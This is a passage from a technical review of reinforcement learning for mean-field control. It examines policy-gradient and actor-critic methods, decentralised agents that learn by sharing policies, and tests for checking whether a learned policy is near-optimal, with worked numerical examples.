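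Meunier and colleagues prove that the bias of their estimate is of order σ when r, T and the policy vary smoothly with μ. The constant multiplying σ grows exponentially with the horizon if the population affects transitions or policies, because errors in ∇ log μ at one step enter the estimate for the next. With four states, two actions and a sensitivity constant of 0.1, their formula gives a growth factor of 1.58 per step.

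The noise is a more serious problem. The worst term in the bound on the mean squared error is of order σ^(−2T−4) divided by the number of trajectories. Halving σ halves the bias but multiplies this term by 256 for T = 2 and by about 16,000 for T = 5. The constants also contain 1/μₜ(x)², so a state that holds 1% of the population contributes a factor of 10,000. The method is therefore poorly suited to problems whose best distribution leaves some states almost empty.

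These guarantees apply to a single gradient estimate, so the evidence on the final policy comes from experiments. On the computer network, Meunier and colleagues train the policy on runs of three steps, to limit the exponential growth, and evaluate it on runs of fifty. Because the discount factor is 0.5, the rewards in a training run carry about 94% of the total discounted weight, so the test shows little about problems with long-term consequences. Smaller values of σ make training more erratic without improving the policy. The population's distribution eventually resembles the one that earlier work found with mean-field Q-learning, but that method is also approximate, so the resemblance does not establish that the policy is close to optimal.

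In a further experiment, agents on a ring of ten nodes try to match a target distribution within five steps. Each agent can stay or move one node, and moving costs 0.01. A Q-learning table with the grid spacings used above would have about 10²⁵ entries. The policy gradient uses a two-layer network and 100,000 training episodes of 500 trajectories each. Training is faster and more stable with σ = 1 or 2 than with σ = 0.5 or 0.75, although the final distributions for σ = 1 and σ = 2 differ visibly.

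A planner can avoid estimating ∇ log μ by perturbing θ and comparing the population's total rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing c by 0.05 changes the average reward by 0.15, which gives the correct slope of 3. But each trial requires running the whole population, and the estimates become noisy when θ has thousands of components. This approach suits linear-quadratic problems, where the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the best policy has few parameters. Carmona and Laurière prove that a model-free policy gradient converges for these problems, even when the planner observes only a finite population.

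### Policy gradients in continuous time

In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Mean-Field Control*, Bayraktar, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) derive a gradient formula for agents that follow a diffusion. Their method assumes known dynamics, so it does not yet learn from data, but they design it as a basis for methods that do. They write V(s, μ) for the value, under the current policy, of an agent at position s in a population with distribution μ. Agents randomize their actions and receive an extra reward for the entropy of their choices, which encourages exploration.

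The gradient has two terms. Each is the product of ∇ log π and an advantage, which is the rate at which an action adds to value. The first term measures the effect of the agent's own action on its value and corresponds to the −1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The second measures how the actions of agents elsewhere change its value through μ and corresponds to the 4. Both advantages can be computed from V and its derivatives, whereas an earlier method had to solve a second differential equation for the gradient itself.

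For a fixed policy, V solves a linear version of the HJB equation. Bayraktar, Hernandez and colleagues approximate V by a weighted sum of chosen functions that depend on μ only through a few averages, such as the mean position. They then improve the policy with the gradient formula and repeat both steps. They prove the formula when the discount rate is large enough relative to the growth of the dynamics, but do not prove that the repeated updates converge to an optimal policy.

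The first test has an exact solution. An agent in state s drifts towards the population mean m at rate s − m and can add a velocity a. The reward is −(s − m)² − m² − a²/2 plus 0.2 times the entropy, and the discount rate is 1. The policy draws a from a normal distribution with mean ω₁(s − m) + ω₂m, so the algorithm has to find only ω₁ and ω₂. After 1,000 updates with 100 trajectories each, both are close to the values from the exact equations.

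However, these equations do not match the printed reward. They give ω₁ = −0.56 and ω₂ = −1.56, but the best ω₂ for the printed reward is −1. The mean moves at rate ω₂m, so it contributes m² times (1 + ω₂²/2)/(1 − 2ω₂) to the discounted cost. The factor multiplying m² is 0.500 at ω₂ = −1 and 0.538 at ω₂ = −1.56. The value −1.56 would be correct if the reward penalised s² instead of (s − m)². The experiment therefore confirms the algorithm only if the code used a reward that matches the equations.

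In the second test, agents move in the plane from around (−2, 0) to (2, 0) and are penalized for being in a crowd. There is no exact solution, so the paper reports that the reward rises and the trajectories reach the target. With the parameters used, the penalty for distance from the target is 8,000 per unit of time at the start, while the crowd penalty is never more than 10. A policy that ignores the crowd could therefore produce almost the same reward curve.

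Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies*, learn without a model in continuous time and allow rewards and dynamics to depend on the joint distribution of states and actions. They use deterministic policies, which avoids optimising over action probabilities, and explore by perturbing either the actions or the policy's parameters. They test the method on agents who align their velocities and on traders whose combined sales move the price. *Mean-Field PhiBE* (2026) addresses learning in continuous time from data available only at discrete times.

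### Agents that learn by communicating

All these methods rely on a central learner. Benjamin and Abate instead give each of 500 agents its own neural network for q, and train all the networks during a single run that cannot be reset. The agents communicate with neighbours within a certain radius.

Each agent estimates μ by counting the agents in the cells it can see and exchanging counts with other agents. It knows the total number of agents, N, and spreads those not yet counted evenly over the cells for which it has no count. For example, if the counts cover 420 of 500 agents in 60 of 100 cells, it assigns two agents to each of the other 40 cells.

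The agents also exchange their latest rewards, and each trains on the average of the rewards it has collected. This average can be a biased estimate of the population's average reward, because neighbours are often in the same crowded or empty area and receive similar rewards.

Finally, the agents exchange policies. After each round of training, every agent tests its new policy for a number of steps and broadcasts the result along with its network's weights. Each agent then adopts one of the policies in its neighbourhood, choosing those that performed better with higher probability.

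The agents rank policies by individual return, since the average return would not distinguish between policies. This can spread selfish behaviour. Suppose half the agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, everyone is in range, and the odds of adopting a policy rise by a factor of e for each extra unit of return. The share of cooperators then falls to 27% after one exchange and 12% after two, and the average reward falls from 1.5 to 0.81 and then to 0.36.

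Benjamin and Abate exclude such cases from their theorems. They assume that an agent's return depends only on the intrinsic quality of its policy and on how many others share it. Sharing a policy raises the return in coordination games and lowers it in anti-coordination games. They also assume that the tests rank the policies correctly. Under these assumptions, they prove that exchanging policies gives a higher expected return after an update than learning alone. For anti-coordination games, the proof also requires that better quality always outweighs the loss of diversity. If the agents also have accurate estimates of μ and the average reward, and all end up with the same policy, they do better in expectation than under a central learner. The theorems compare single updates and do not show that learning converges or how much data it needs.

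The central learner in this comparison is weak because it trains one agent's network and copies the result to everyone. If update quality is normally distributed, the best of 500 updates is about three standard deviations above the average. A central planner could also test all 500 updates and choose the best, so the advantage comes from selection rather than decentralisation.

The experiments use six grid games, two in which agents should gather and four in which they should spread out. With a single exchange per round, communicating agents outperform isolated ones in all six games, and the isolated agents hardly improve. Communicating agents also outperform the central learner in the four spreading games. In the gathering games, they outperform it only when the communication radius is large, and do worse with radii up to 0.6 of the grid's diagonal. Smaller radii generally work better in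 the spreading games because too much copying makes the agents behave alike. Tests with parts of the algorithm removed suggest that exchanging policies accounts for most of the benefit. The population does not affect transitions in any of the games, so the results do not show how the method handles such effects.

### Checking a claim of near-optimality

A learned policy may fall short of the optimum for several reasons, and one total reward cannot separate them. A planner can change one thing at a time:

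| Source of error | Test |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Train several times with different random numbers, then with more data. Evaluate each finished policy on fresh runs and look at the worst one. |
| Function approximation | Use a larger network or a wider class of policies. On a small problem, compare with a full table. |
| Discretisation | Halve the width of the bins, the grid spacing or the time step, and retrain. |
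| Finite N | Run the same finished policy with N, 4N and 16N agents, and compare with its value in the limit. |

If the finite-N error stops shrinking as N grows, the policy may be discontinuous at a distribution that the population often occupies, as in the robot example with 101 agents.

These tests show whether a result is stable, but neither stability nor a rising reward curve shows that a policy is close to optimal. To judge that, the planner needs the exact optimum of a small case, or at least an upper bound. In Benjamin and Abate's game of dispersing over a grid, an agent that stands still earns −log μ(x) before rescaling. The average over the population is the entropy of μ, which is at most log G on a grid with G cells. The planner can compare any learned policy with this bound. The benchmark itself is also worth checking, as the mismatch in the continuous-time test shows.

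A third experiment by Meunier and colleagues is small enough to separate the errors completely. Agents are in state 0 or 1 and can stay or try to move, which succeeds with probability 0.5 from state 0 and 0.8 from state 1. The average reward at each step is

μ(1) − μ(1)² − 10 |μ(1) − 0.4|

so the population should have 40% of its agents in state 1. (The paper gives the target as a Bernoulli distribution with parameter 0.6, which matches its optimal policy only if 0.6 is the share in state 0.) There are two steps and a final reward. An optimal policy is to stay with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.25 in state 1, which brings an infinite population to the target in one step from any start. If 80% start in state 1, this policy earns −3.36 in total, compared with −11.52 if nobody ever moves.

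The problem needs no grid, so there is no discretisation error. The learner chooses one probability for each state, and the optimal policy has this form, so there is no approximation error either. What remains in the infinite population is the error from sampling and from the perturbation σ. Training takes 5,000 episodes, or roughly 40 million simulated steps. The average error over five runs in the probability of staying in state 1 is shown below, with the resulting loss when the other probability is exact:

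| σ | Error in the probability | Loss in total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0051 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.0104 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.0176 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.0538 | 0.52 |

The experiment does not test finite populations, but the error they add is easy to calculate. If N agents follow the exact optimal policy, each is in state 1 with probability 0.4 after every step, independently of the others. The share of agents in state 1 therefore misses the target by about 0.39/√N on average, and the total reward falls short of the limit by about 7.8/√N. This shortfall is 0.79 for a hundred agents, 0.08 for ten thousand and 0.008 for a million. With σ = 0.2, it is larger than the learning error for populations of fewer than about 25,000 agents.

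For a hundred agents, much of this shortfall is avoidable, because the learned policy keeps moving agents back and forth even when exactly 40 of them are in state 1. A central controller could instead send 50 of the 80 agents in state 1 towards state 0 at the first step, then move only as many as needed to correct the result. This would reduce the shortfall to about 0.3.
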